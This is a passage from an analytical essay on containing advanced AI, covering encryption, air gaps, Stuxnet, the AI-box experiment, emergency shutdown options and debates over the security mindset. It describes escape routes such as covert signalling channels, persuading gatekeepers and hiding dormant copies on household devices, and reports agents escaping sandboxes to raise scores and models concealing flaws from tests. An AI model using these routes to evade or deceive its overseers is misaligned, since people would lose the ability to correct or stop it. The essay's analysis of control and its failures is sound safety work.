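Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. At each step, the researchers assume AIvan is more capable and give Alice and Bob a new defence. If AIvan can find encryption keys stored on a computer, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. They also add Faraday shielding, which blocks radio signals, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. By the end, AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob turn to a one-time pad.

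A one-time pad is a string of random bits as long as the message. To encrypt the message, Alice combines each bit of it with the matching bit of the pad:

cᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ kᵢ

Here m is the message, k is the pad, c is the encrypted text, and ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. Bob decrypts c with his copy of the pad. AIvan sees only c. For any message m′ of the right length, exactly one pad, k′ = c ⊕ m′, would have produced c, and every pad is equally likely. With n bits, P(c | m′) = 2⁻ⁿ whatever m′ is, so by Bayes' theorem P(m′ | c) = P(m′). AIvan therefore learns only the message's length, because c is as consistent with "attack" as with "defend".

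Even unlimited computing power can't break a one-time pad, because it can't pick out the right message from the other possible messages. Most encryption is weaker in principle, because it relies on a calculation that nobody knows how to do quickly, and a superintelligence might find a shortcut.

But the proof assumes that Alice and Bob make the pad truly at random, share it in secret and never reuse it. Soviet agencies broke the last rule in the 1940s by issuing duplicate pages, and American codebreakers eventually read about 3,000 of their messages in whole or in part. The proof was still correct, but one of its assumptions no longer held.

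### What each barrier leaves to people

Four of the safeguards in this debate have the same weakness. Each blocks something specific and relies on its operators for the rest.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What people still have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap (no network connection) | Attacks and copying over a network | Controlling every disk, USB stick and laptop that crosses it |
| Faraday cage (an enclosure of conducting material) | Most radio signals | Keeping the door shut, filtering the cables and leaving phones outside |
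| Bandwidth limit | Large transfers, such as copying a model's weights | Deciding what to do about a short message |
| Encryption | Reading data without the key | Protecting the key and the machines at each end |

An air gap alone doesn't stop a computer from sending signals. Arbital describes a program that turns a computer into a crude transmitter on mobile phone frequencies by controlling how it uses its memory. A Faraday cage would block that signal, but the article warns that the designers might not have thought of something else. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a paper on containing systems whose connections change, cites a catalogue of ways researchers have made isolated machines send out information, including through sound, heat and light. A Faraday cage doesn't block signals carried by heat or by vibrations in the floor. Most of these channels need a receiver nearby, so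 controlling what people bring into the room matters as much as the cage.

Bandwidth limits can be very effective against the theft of a model's weights. At 1,000 bits per second, sending Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 700 years if each took up one byte. But a 3,000-character page of text would take 24 seconds and a 128-bit encryption key about an eighth of a second, so the limit wouldn't stop a persuasive letter or a stolen key from getting out. A RAND report on protecting AI companies' research makes a similar point about trade secrets, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

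A much tighter limit could block the letter too. The safest design Arbital suggests is a machine that only answers whether a mathematical statement is provable, and sends out no more than 20 bits at controlled times. Twenty bits allow about a million different replies but can't hold three letters of ordinary text. The timing must be controlled because a delay can also carry information, as it did in the password system that replied more slowly to better guesses. The article still doesn't describe this machine as certain to be safe, and the machine would be useless for nearly everything people want from AI.

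Commercial AI is moving away from isolation, and an air gap can't protect anyone from a system that its developer has deliberately connected to millions of people's email. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a CNN report that Apple's AI features would have access to users' messages, photos and calendars. It also cites researchers who found 20 security flaws in 11 software frameworks for building products on language models. Nineteen of the flaws let an attacker run code remotely.

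### Stuxnet and the gap at Natanz

Critics of the RAND argument reply that human attackers have already defeated air gaps and other safeguards on the list, often with help from insiders, and that a superintelligence should do better. Their standard example is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant and may have destroyed about a thousand of them. The centrifuges' control systems had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the program in on a USB stick. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged this.

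Stuxnet got past the air gap at Natanz because of the way people operated the plant. No signal crossed the gap, so the attack is consistent with the physical claim that data can't cross without something to carry it.

*Reachability, Not Observation* explains how a defender can miss this. An inspector may correctly find that a machine has no network connection at that moment, but the inspector also needs to count every channel through which disks or USB sticks ever cross the gap. For example, if engineers bring in updates once a month, an inspection on most days will find nothing wrong, yet twelve deliveries will cross the gap in a year. The paper concludes that in a recorded breach of this kind, the machine was disconnected at any given moment, but the attack used a connection that formed over time as media were carried across.

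This argument defends the physics fairly, but it is a weak defence of air gaps as a safeguard because the physical limit always comes with people and procedures around it. A plant that never accepted an update or let anyone in would be hard to run. Separating the physical limit from those people and procedures is still useful because it shows what to fix. After Stuxnet, strict control of USB sticks would have closed the route, while a thicker wall or a second disconnected cable would have added nothing.

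Stuxnet is mixed evidence for the more modest claim that barriers delay attackers and expose them. The air gap made the attack much harder, since the attackers needed years of preparation and a way to get the program into the building. However, the plant was replacing unusual numbers of centrifuges months before anyone identified the cause. An attacker who can make sabotage look like ordinary breakdowns may get past the barrier and still avoid detection.

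Containment would also have to stop the AI from sending things out. This is harder in one respect, because people would build the system for its answers and so would carry its output across the gap on purpose. A computer program or machine design could do harm long after it left.

Engineers can make security less dependent on daily discipline. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings for running AI models that include data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. The diodes should keep working even if an employee forgets a rule. But the design is meant mainly to protect models from the most capable foreign governments, and a data centre that serves customers has to let answers out.

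Another approach is to prove mathematically that software will allow only a short list of actions. *Containment Verification* (2026) argues that a more capable AI can't defeat such a boundary through the actions the proof covers. It could get out only if the running software differed from the specification or the specification left something out. The guarantee is strong when the permitted actions are narrow, but it fails if one of them is running any command, much as Claude Code's approval rules failed when users approved everything in Python. The proof also doesn't cover the AI persuading people.

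### Talking the guard round

Yudkowsky tested that last route with a role-playing game, the AI-box experiment. He played an AI on an isolated computer, and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win by refusing until time ran out, and had usually declared beforehand that no argument would work.

Yudkowsky won the first two games in 2002. He later played three more for money, winning one and losing two. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders know only the results.

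Yudkowsky's three wins in five games show that some people who expect to hold out don't, but not how often this happens. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and they were in fact volunteers interested in the question. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody can check whether Yudkowsky's arguments would work on a trained guard, or whether they depended on its being a game, where letting the AI out would hurt nobody. Nor can anyone use the transcripts to train better gatekeepers. The two losses aren't reassuring either, because something far more persuasive than Yudkowsky might have won those games.

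Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that people are a way around technical barriers, but argue that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may give the AI away, especially if several people have to agree. A made-up example shows how much it matters that failed attempts are detected. Suppose three guards must all consent, and the AI has an independent 20% chance of persuading each of them on every attempt. A single attempt then has a 0.8% chance of success (0.2³). If nobody ever reports an attempt, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 55%.

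Suppose that a guard who refuses has an even chance of reporting the attempt, and that one report is enough to shut the AI off. Each guard gives in 20% of the time, refuses quietly 40% of the time and reports the attempt 40% of the time. The chance that the AI succeeds before anyone reports it is 0.2³ ÷ (1 − (0.6³ − 0.2³)), or about 1%, however many attempts it makes. Requiring three guards to give in helps, but most of the protection against an AI that keeps trying comes from the reports.

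If the same argument worked on all three guards, that would be a common-cause failure, and the chance of success could be close to 20%. A report does no good if the staff who receive it carry on anyway, as they did after an alert about OpenAI's agents in June 2026. Nobody knows whether 20% is close to right for a superintelligence. According to Arbital, it is extremely likely that any such system could manipulate the people it communicates with, and human brains are systems "with no security guarantees".

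*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the key issue is how quickly an AI could turn persuasion into authority over something critical. Persuading a guard who can open only one door would help the AI much less than persuading an administrator who can open them all, so dividing up authority limits the damage even when persuasion works. The paper also argues that a fast escape requires a flaw, the information and access to exploit it, and enough time before people respond, all of which depend on how people built the particular system.

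That reply has some force against the idea that intelligence can get around anything. It is weaker against an argument the paper attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from very little evidence. If so, people can't safely assume it lacks information just because they never supplied it. They would have to restrict what it can do instead, which is easier to verify.

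### Maginot Syndrome and the Omni Test

According to Arbital, this whole contest is a mistake. It calls strengthening a barrier that an attacker can walk around "Maginot Syndrome", after the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. Its main example is the hundred-metre gate in the desert. Another would be thickening the walls of an AI's box while the AI can still talk to people.

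Security experts can make it so hard for a foreign government to read somebody's files that its agents have to break into the person's home. The article counts this as a success against human opponents. But it argues that adequate security against a superintelligence, which might be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, is probably unobtainable, and that people would struggle to know even if they had it. It therefore recommends that developers avoid facing such an opponent at all.

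In the article's Omni Test, developers consider whether an AI would hurt us, or want to defeat our other safeguards, if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, they have built the wrong AI, even if it is currently too weak to act. According to the article, such an AI is already using their computers to search for ways to bring about something they don't want, and they shouldn't run that search and hope it finds nothing. The article compares this to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the software without first working out how often that happens.

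*Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, a companion article, separates three ways of keeping an AI safe and prefers the first two:

| Approach | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | The AI works out the right action | It wants to help, and understands what help would be |
| Limiting | The AI doesn't work on dangerous matters at all | It never makes plans about its own guards |
| Opposing | People try to stop the AI from succeeding | It plans an escape, and a locked door prevents it |

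Air gaps and Faraday cages are useful only if an AI is trying to get out. The article says that even a concrete bunker lined with explosives might be a sensible precaution in case the AI turns out to be hostile, but it objects to making the bunker the main defence.

The Omni Test is a good standard for a design, but nobody can carry it out. Developers can't make a model all-powerful to see what it would do, and they can't infer this from its behaviour while it is weak. Researchers already have trouble using simulations to predict what present models will do on the real internet. A developer who believes that a model passes could easily be wrong, and the bunker is meant for that case.

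Passing the test would not rule out accidents either. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary malfunctions could cause a loss of control even if researchers learned how to give AI the right goals. They recommend giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires. This has some of the advantages of limiting, because an AI with no email account can't send emails that someone would need to intercept. But it becomes a form of opposing if the AI wants the account, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting more access.

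The two sides are partly advising different people. A developer can follow Arbital's advice and refuse to build an AI that fails the Omni Test. A power station operator can't control what other people build, so can only defend against a hostile AI by opposing it. Barriers around power stations and weapons would also work against an AI that a criminal or a government had directed to attack them. Designing a different AI well would not prevent such an attack. Critics of RAND accept this advantage, but doubt that anyone could protect enough of the many weapons, water systems and connected cars in time, especially if AI went from manageable to overwhelming in months.

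### Last resorts after an AI has spread

Once an AI has copied itself around the world, there is no single place to put a barrier. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered only measures with worldwide reach that the US government might take alone and at short notice, and set out what would have to be true for each to work.

The most drastic emergency shutdown is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. The pulse peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and could ruin the parts connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, which would cut that to 50 volts. Large data centres, the obvious targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer doubts that anyone could know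 the real effect without setting off a pulse.

Each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. At that rate, covering all the world's land would take 1,500. The atmosphere would need an unknown amount of time to recover between explosions, which would give the AI time to react.

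The pulse might do more damage to power grids, cutting off the AI's electricity even if its computers survived. But people depend on the same grids, and an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover sooner than they did, so the attack could harm people more than the AI. It would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, and notes that if the government knew where the AI was, cutting the power there would be better.

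Shutting down the internet sounds less destructive. It could stop an AI from making more copies of itself, or keep the copies from working together. There are three ways to attempt it, but a capable AI might get around each of them.

| Method | What the US government would need | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that connect networks | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably foreign | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
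| Shut down the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the US | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect the physical hubs and undersea cables | Access to well over 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables | Use satellites, private cables and local networks |

The name system is the easiest of these for the United States to attack, but also the least promising. It exists because people find names easier to remember than numbers, and an AI wouldn't need it. Most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, because other computers store copies of the answers. Shutting it down would mainly stop people from using the internet, including those trying to fight the AI.

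Physical disconnection could do more, because traffic is concentrated. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of it. The remaining capacity might still be enough for an AI that had already spread, because sending short instructions to its copies would take far less capacity than copying itself had. Even a complete shutdown would leave every copy running where it was, and people would have to find them all without the internet.

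The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. One proposal is for "digital vermin", programs that would break into computers, rewrite themselves to survive there and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. The other is a hunter/killer AI that would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it had broken into.

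Vermeer considers this approach more likely to work, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI has to be strong enough to beat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and the restrictions that keep it safe could also make it lose. A kill switch in the digital vermin would let people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

Vermeer suggests combining the measures, starting with counter-AI, then restricting the internet, and using the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the measures can interfere with one another. A hunter/killer AI that spreads over the internet can't follow its target once the internet is down, and a pulse could destroy the data centres it runs on. The combination is therefore weaker than three independent defences would be, and Vermeer says that even a layered response might not be enough.

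He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should prepare together beforehand and, above all, prevent the situation from arising. He left out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre, and anything that depended on lengthy cooperation with other countries. His finding is therefore limited to showing that one government probably couldn't improvise an effective worldwide response.

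A government attempting an emergency shutdown might not know what it was fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or somebody else. Many thought that if an AI was responsible and had spread as far as the scenario described, an effective response might be nearly impossible. These are opinions from a role-playing exercise, but a real government would also have to work out who was responsible. If it shut down networks while wrongly blaming another country, it could start a war and leave the AI running.

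An AI may also remain on devices after its activity stops. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a scenario in which the AI hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that people are relaxing the emergency measures, the program restarts the AI. The scenario is speculative, but it identifies a gap in any plan that ends when the attacks stop. If people can't confirm that the AI is gone, they have to keep the networks off, replace the equipment or risk a restart.

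### Switching off a single system

An off switch on one system looks far better than any of these measures because it is cheap, needs no nuclear weapons, and would work whether the AI was hostile or had broken down. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes interruptibility, the ability to stop a system while it is running, among ten principles for managing AI agents. But an off switch only works if people notice the danger in time, can reach the system, and have someone willing to use the switch.

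People can be too slow to notice a problem, especially if the AI is trying not to alarm them. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, modelled on the rules that halt stock trading in a crash and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. He wants people to authorise most measures against a hostile AI step by step, because the AI will adapt and because automatically shutting down something like a power grid on a false alarm could be a catastrophe. That is sensible for a grid, but a false alarm at a single data centre would do much less harm, so there is a good case for an automatic circuit breaker there, whether the cause is an accident or a hostile AI.

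Shutting down an AI also requires knowing where it is running. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue AI would try to copy itself to more. A company that has planned for a shutdown can still switch off every copy it runs itself, but not copies on other people's computers, where open-weight models normally run. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI has escaped but before it has secured backups, when it still depends on computers that people can identify. An off switch is most useful before that period ends, but that is also when people will probably have the least evidence against the AI.

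Someone then has to decide that the evidence is good enough. As a rough guide, shutting a system down is worthwhile if

p × q × H > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, q is the chance that the shutdown works, H is the harm it would prevent and C is what the shutdown costs. Suppose a test run is worth $100,000, an escape would do $1 billion of damage and the switch is certain to work. Staff should then stop the run if they think there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape. Suppose instead that shutting down the internet would cost $1 trillion, has a 20% chance of working and could prevent $10 trillion of damage. The government would need to be more than 50% sure. These figures are invented, but they show why a doubtful alert should be enough to stop a test and could never be enough to shut down the internet.

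Real decisions are harder because the people who lose by stopping a model are often not the people at risk if it keeps running. A developer loses the test run, or its customers' business, while an escape might mostly harm others. If hospitals and banks rely on the model, switching it off will harm them too, and that harm grows as more organisations depend on it. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power, so that a shutdown does less harm and leaders are able to order one. A hospital can prepare on a smaller scale by holding regular drills without its AI system, which also test whether the off switch works.

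## Does a way of thinking made for human attackers fit AI?

Air gaps, Faraday cages and emergency shutdowns make sense only if an AI might work against the people running it. Security engineers can assume they have an opponent, because thieves and spies exist. Critics of the security mindset doubt that AI developers should assume the same. Some also think the habit makes developers worry about the wrong failures or defend the wrong place.

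### A trained model is not an attacker

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that a 99% success rate is a much better result in AI training than in computer security. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon block almost none, because attackers will adapt to it. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is, in his view, very close to a solution, because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to improve its score, doesn't change how it works in response to a developer's precautions.

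Pope accepts that users attack models, but points out that ChatGPT "isn't trying to jailbreak itself". He also doesn't think an AI needs to resist every possible input to have good values. Pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone behave badly, and a decent person tries to avoid such situations. He thinks it would be far easier to give an AI a similar tendency to avoid them than to make it immune to attack.

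He also argues that neural networks are too unlike secure software for the same intuitions to apply. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm, whereas adding a password's salt after hashing instead of before makes the salt nearly useless. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that tolerates arbitrary changes can still fail when something searches for its weak point.

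In a later essay, *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Byrnes is much more pessimistic.

Whether a 99% success rate is good enough depends on how often developers rely on it. If they trained 50 powerful models and each had an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one bad model. Tests that caught nine in ten bad models would cut the chance of one going undetected to about 5%. But a bad model that could recognise a test might hide the problem, and developers would then face an opponent after all. Pope agrees that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but denies that this future possibility makes today's work on training adversarial.

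In the comments under Arbital's article on the AI safety mindset, Paul Christiano wrote that it was reasonable to assume that a system built to maximise something might do it extremely well. He found it much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent might produce a hostile superintelligence, and he thought the article had defended only the first assumption.

Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search causes similar problems whether or not anything is hostile. The article discusses the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing what it senses would do science and create art, since both reveal patterns. But the AI could score far higher by building devices that send out long strings of zeros in encrypted form and then reveal the key. The encrypted data would look random until the key arrived, when all of it would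 shrink to almost nothing. Nothing in this example is hostile, but the designer still has to think of the highest-scoring option before the AI finds it, just as a security engineer has to anticipate a thief.

Yudkowsky also argued that training a system towards one goal usually gives it a somewhat different goal, which an advanced system might conceal. Christiano agreed that this was a real problem but did not agree that it closely resembled computer security.

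The sandbox escapes by OpenAI's agents support Yudkowsky's point about search. Training had probably encouraged the agents to look for ways around impossible tasks, although no user was attacking anything. The escapes are much weaker evidence of hostility, since the agents were trying to get a better score. Google's Gemini models didn't scheme unprompted in realistic tests. Developers therefore have good reason to guard against a model that searches hard for ways around a rule, even if they agree with Pope that the training process isn't an enemy.

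### Credit only for demonstrated failures

In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer called lc complains that people who predict security failures have an advantage over people who predict that things will be fine. If the failure happens, they look wise, and if it doesn't, people forget the prediction. This gives them an incentive to list everything that could go wrong, however unlikely. Alarming predictions also help security researchers get paid.

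According to lc, the hackers' remedy is the rude slogan in the title, which tells critics to produce a proof of concept or leave. Critics get no credit for a flaw until they have shown that it can be exploited, at least on a toy program.

The post illustrates this with an invented conversation about fingerd, a real network program from the 1980s. A partygoer who has heard of buffer overflows warns the programmer that an attacker could overwrite the program's instructions. They agree to make the instructions read-only, which protects against an attack that normally can't happen and leaves the real flaw open. In a second version, the programmer demands a demonstration. While working on it for eight weeks, the partygoer finds that the original idea was wrong and develops an attack that changes the address the program jumps to next, so they can choose a defence that stops it. A cleverer attack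 still succeeds later, so lc claims only that demonstrations give people a better starting point.

One reader objected that hardly anyone outside the leading companies had models capable enough to demonstrate anything important. lc replied that people could show many of the predicted failures on public models. That answer is stronger now that anyone can download a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

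Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for making claims about superintelligence that yield no testable predictions about earlier systems. They write for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument. They also dispute the book's claim that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it is hard to control but can't take over the world. They argue that developers could find and fix problems during that stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

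Waiting for a demonstration is a problem when the harm is too large to allow even once. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in a given decade, so ten years without one would be little evidence about whether the warning was right. Yudkowsky and Soares think a hostile superintelligence would cause harm this large, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

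The 2026 incidents partly support each side. Sceptics can no longer dismiss an AI escaping from its sandbox as hypothetical, because it has happened. The incidents also look like the middle stage that Barnett and colleagues predicted, since the damage was limited and Anthropic's later models behaved better in a simulated test. But small failures make AI safer only if people act on them in time. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and its repair lasted less than two days.

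lc's rule is a good way to decide whose warnings deserve credit. It is a poor way to decide on precautions when the first failure could be irreversible. There, a developer should ask for the nearest safe demonstration, such as an escape from an inner sandbox into an outer one.

### Tolerating some fraud

Banks don't try to stop every fraud. In a comment under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a former fraud-prevention consultant argued that this might be sensible, because fraud losses are a tiny part of a bank's costs and a hundredfold increase is unlikely. The commenter wrote that if security experts were right about the danger, the world's financial system would be about to collapse.

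Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and technology, says in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* that thieves use stolen card numbers and similar details to take $10 billion to $20 billion a year from businesses. An online shop could prevent much of this fraud by requiring an in-person handshake before each sale, but it would also lose most of its honest customers.

A simple model shows how much fraud a seller should accept. Let m be the profit on an order as a share of its price, and f the chance that the order is fraudulent. An honest order earns m, while a fraudulent one loses the cost of the goods, 1 − m. Accepting the order pays if

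(1 − f)m > f(1 − m)

which simplifies to f < m. A software company with a 90% margin could accept an order that was 80% likely to be fraudulent. A shop that makes 10% on game consoles should refuse an order with a 20% chance of fraud. The model ignores fees and the risk of attracting more fraudsters, but it fits McKenzie's observation that sellers with low margins have to screen customers much more carefully.

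This works because a fraudulent order can't cost the seller much more than the goods, and the seller soon finds out about it. With thousands of orders, the seller can also check its estimate of f. An AI developer can treat many failures, such as an occasional rude reply, the same way. But profits can't make up for a failure that leads to a pandemic, and nobody can estimate the probability of such a failure from last month's figures.

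The seller in this model also bears its own losses. McKenzie notes that with identity theft, companies can gamble with other people's money, and he sees a role for regulation there. AI developers are often in a similar position, taking risks whose losses would fall on others.

Another commenter replied to the consultant that, with many small holes, they couldn't be sure the losses would stay small. Regulators now seem to share the worry. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) describes everyday AI fraud as a growing concern but attacks on financial infrastructure as the bigger threat. The US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met leading Wall Street figures to discuss Mythos, a model that Anthropic said could cripple major financial institutions. Imperfect safeguards can still give more protection when layered, but the extra layers help much less if one attack can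 get through them all.

Christiano raised a different concern in his comments. He thought some proposals for controlling AI would fail because they made the AI a hundred times as expensive to run. Researchers who spend their time on unlikely attacks may neglect this more ordinary problem. He therefore preferred to look first for approaches that might work at all, and to apply the security mindset once researchers understood the options better. This order makes sense for research, because an insecure idea on paper harms nobody, but it is much riskier for a system already in use.

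### Stopping misuse outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people often put defences in the wrong place. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, where an attacker tries to use its output. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a thief. An email filter has more information, such as who sent the message and where its links lead.

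Axios suggests a second check before any large payment as a defence against AI scams. This works whichever model wrote the message, even an open one with its refusals removed. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2023) argues that attackers will get into AI systems themselves through flaws in ordinary software, because models run on ordinary computers connected to the internet.

The attacks of autumn 2026 fit this view well, since the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it saw. Downstream defences also helped when the AI itself was the attacker. A volunteer rejected the malicious code from AISI's agent, and Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm.

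The argument is less convincing when the people downstream can't defend themselves quickly. A company can install a software fix in hours, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months, so filtering biology text from a model's training data may be worthwhile even if it only delays an attacker. Downstream defence also leaves the work to every hospital, school and small business, and many of them will do it badly. A developer can protect all of them with one change to its model, provided attackers can't switch to another one.

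### Starting from hazards instead of threats

In her 2023 paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety assurance, argues that threat modelling is the wrong tool for most questions about AI safety. Threat modelling is a security method, meant to protect a system from its surroundings, whereas safety is about preventing the system from harming them. A threat model covers who might attack an AI, so it can miss the harm that the AI does when nobody attacks it.

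Hazard analysis starts with conditions that could lead to harm, whatever causes them. Analysts rate how severe and how likely each harm is, decide how much risk is tolerable, and add requirements to reduce any risk above that level. For example, a designer may require a self-driving car to get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement by cutting in front of a cyclist, so a hazard analysis might add that it must not cross a lane line if this would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

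The analysts also have to specify where and how people will use the system, because a car that is safe on a clear motorway may not be safe in a city. For a general-purpose model, Khlaaf wants a separate assessment of each use.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) applies a similar distinction to the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves. These frameworks mostly check whether a model stays within limits the developer has set. Singhal calls this security, and argues that safety depends on whether society would accept the risk from the whole system, including the people who use it. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but laws, training and social norms do more to stop people shooting one another. Singhal grants that limits on a model can make people safer, but says they do not prove the system is safe.

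The Minab strike supports both writers. Analysts building a threat model might have asked whether an enemy could tamper with the target list, but the record was already wrong without any tampering. In a hazard analysis, they would have had to ask what happens when a record is out of date.

Khlaaf admits that hazard analysis has its own problems when applied to AI. Engineers can't yet measure how often a model will fail in new ways, and many methods for checking ordinary software don't work on models. Designers also control what a model learns only indirectly, by choosing how it learns.

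The likelihood ratings are also a problem when someone is attacking the system. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model produces biased text with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. That range can describe ordinary use, but an attacker who finds wording that works can use it every time. Khlaaf allows for this by keeping threat modelling as one part of the analysis. This is better because it covers both accidents and attacks.

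Incident records and further tests could help to settle all five disputes:

| Dispute | Evidence that would favour the critics | Evidence that would favour the security mindset |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model behave like an attacker? | Models keep to the rules even when breaking them would raise their scores | Rule-breaking increases with training, or when models think nobody is watching |
| Should precautions wait for demonstrations? | Small failures come well before large ones, and repairs last | Repairs fail with each new model, or a severe failure comes without warning |
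| Can society tolerate some failures? | Losses from AI stay small and steady | A few incidents cause most of the losses |
| Do defences belong downstream? | Stronger models do little damage to organisations with good ordinary security | Well-defended organisations suffer attacks that only the strongest models made possible |
| Should hazard analysis lead? | Most serious incidents involve no attacker | Most involve a person or an AI getting around a safeguard |

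### When a weak safeguard makes things worse

A measure against an unlikely threat can create a real one. In *More Security or Less Insecurity (Transcript of Discussion)*, Christianson complains that countermeasures to "pretend threats" expose him to genuine ones. Rules that force regular password changes are a good example. He adds that a proof of perfect security needs assumptions about how people behave, and these assumptions can hide the real threats.

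A weak safeguard can also take money from a better one or make people confident enough to do something dangerous. OpenAI's short-lived repair, for example, gave staff the confidence to restart the hacking tests.

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) take this worry much further. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she would climb higher and fall further, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They argue that AI safety measures may similarly delay a failure and make it worse.

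Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

They accept some safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous, and handles fixed to the cliff could both prevent a fall and slow one. But they doubt that AI safety can stay ahead of AI's power, because safety depends on fallible people and has to be nearly perfect, whereas causing damage requires no precision.

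The argument can hold even if failure isn't certain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and end the development of dangerous AI, while a later one would kill a million. A safeguard that prevented the early failure would save lives on average only if it left less than a 1% chance of the later one.

But an early failure might not end development. The climber falls back to the ground, while AI developers keep their knowledge and most of their computers. Let q be the chance of the later disaster with the safeguard, and r the chance without it, after people have seen the early disaster. The safeguard then costs fewer lives on average if

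1,000,000q < 10,000 + 1,000,000r

or q − r < 0.01. Withholding it would be better only if the early disaster reduced the chance of the later one by more than a percentage point. That is possible, since disasters often lead to stricter rules. However, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that organisations can learn from failures fast enough to keep up with AI. If they are right, an early disaster would do little to prevent the later one, and leaving out the safeguard would mostly add deaths. Developers can also learn from tests and small incidents without letting 10,000 people die.

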